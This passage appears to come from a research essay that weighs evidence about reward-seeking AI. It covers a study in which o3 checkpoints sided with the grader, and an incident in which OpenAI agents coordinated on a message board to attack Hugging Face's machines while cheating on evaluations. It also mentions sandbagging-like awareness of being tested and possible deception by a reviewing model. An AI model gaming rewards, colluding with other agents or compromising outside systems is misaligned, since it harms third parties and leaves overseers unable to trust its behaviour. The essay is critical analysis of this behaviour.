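A model that seeks the grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by changing what a model believes about the grader, using further training on artificial documents that describe the grader's preferences. They set those preferences against what users or developers want and count how often the model sides with each. Apollo Research, which carried out the study with OpenAI, reports that intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run without safety training, often sided with the grader on coding and alignment tasks, and did so more as training continued.

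This supports the assumption of a proxy maximiser better than examples of cheating do, because the experimenters changed the model's beliefs and observed the effect on its behaviour. But the behaviour was frequent but did not always occur, and the versions of the model tested had not gone through safety training.

The Hugging Face incident contradicts the simplest form of the assumption, that each agent maximises only its own score. In the sample of 100 agents, 21 mentioned helping other agents, and some took part in experiments that offered them no benefit. Many of these agents thought they had already lost their chance of passing, so they may have been giving up little. One agent with a large remaining budget worried about losing its chance but went ahead after others urged it to. The group's behaviour might fit that of a single player maximising the agents' total score, but METR did not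 test that explanation.

In later experiments, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise outside systems can fall by a factor of more than 100 when they run with the software and system prompt of its products. If the scorer stays the same, a pure proxy maximiser would change its behaviour only if the new prompt changed its beliefs about the score or its available actions. A policy that has learned different habits for different settings explains the change more easily. Analysing the proxy alone would not predict when such a policy will cheat.

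The agents also differed from a hostile opponent. They often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and more than 90 per cent of the established participants on the message board joined it anyway. But METR describes one agent that declined to take part and another that avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk. An opponent who wanted to harm Hugging Face would not have had these reservations. The harm resembles the catastrophe that Marklund and colleagues describe, which is a by-product of pursuing another goal, so the value of a zero-sum game would probably overstate the harm these agents would do with the same access.

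### Who collected the evidence

OpenAI trained the models, ran the evaluation, investigated the incident and decided what outsiders could see. METR and Redwood Research sent three researchers for a total of six days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the formal start, but almost all the transcripts it reviewed date from 7 July or later. Its review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so OpenAI's account is the only evidence that training reinforced cheating. That account is more credible because it is unflattering to OpenAI, but it may be incomplete.

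OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report on the incident. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the report. It acknowledges that concern about discouraging future investigations affected some of its editing decisions. For the earlier evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, although METR says it changed no conclusions because of OpenAI's review.

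Because there was so much data, METR delegated much of its analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that the model made errors and tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that it was being deliberately deceptive. METR also had no access to the research model that did most of the damage, so it could not test how that model would behave under other conditions.

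Reports of this kind also favour striking cases. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour from the work of more than 100 researchers, including a system that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to fake success. The collection shows that exploits occur in many kinds of system, but it does not show how often. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, likewise treat the cases in an earlier METR report as examples under particular tasks and software rather than estimates of prevalence.

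OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the message board were probably no more than about 6 per cent of the total. OpenAI supplied the transcripts that METR reviewed, and chose them mainly by searching for agents that had used the board. METR's figures for tampering and motives therefore describe that group, and can't be used to estimate how many of the remaining agents cheated on their own. Evaluations may also misrepresent how models behave elsewhere, since OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has affected the results of some alignment evaluations.

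Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the reward gap for these models, because doing so requires the reward for each training step, the behaviour that earned it and an independent judgement of that behaviour's true worth. Even OpenAI's own count of past hacks depends on reviewing the models' written reasoning, which can miss hacks that aren't mentioned there. Researchers can therefore use these cases to identify a false assumption in a game model, but not to compute the game's value.
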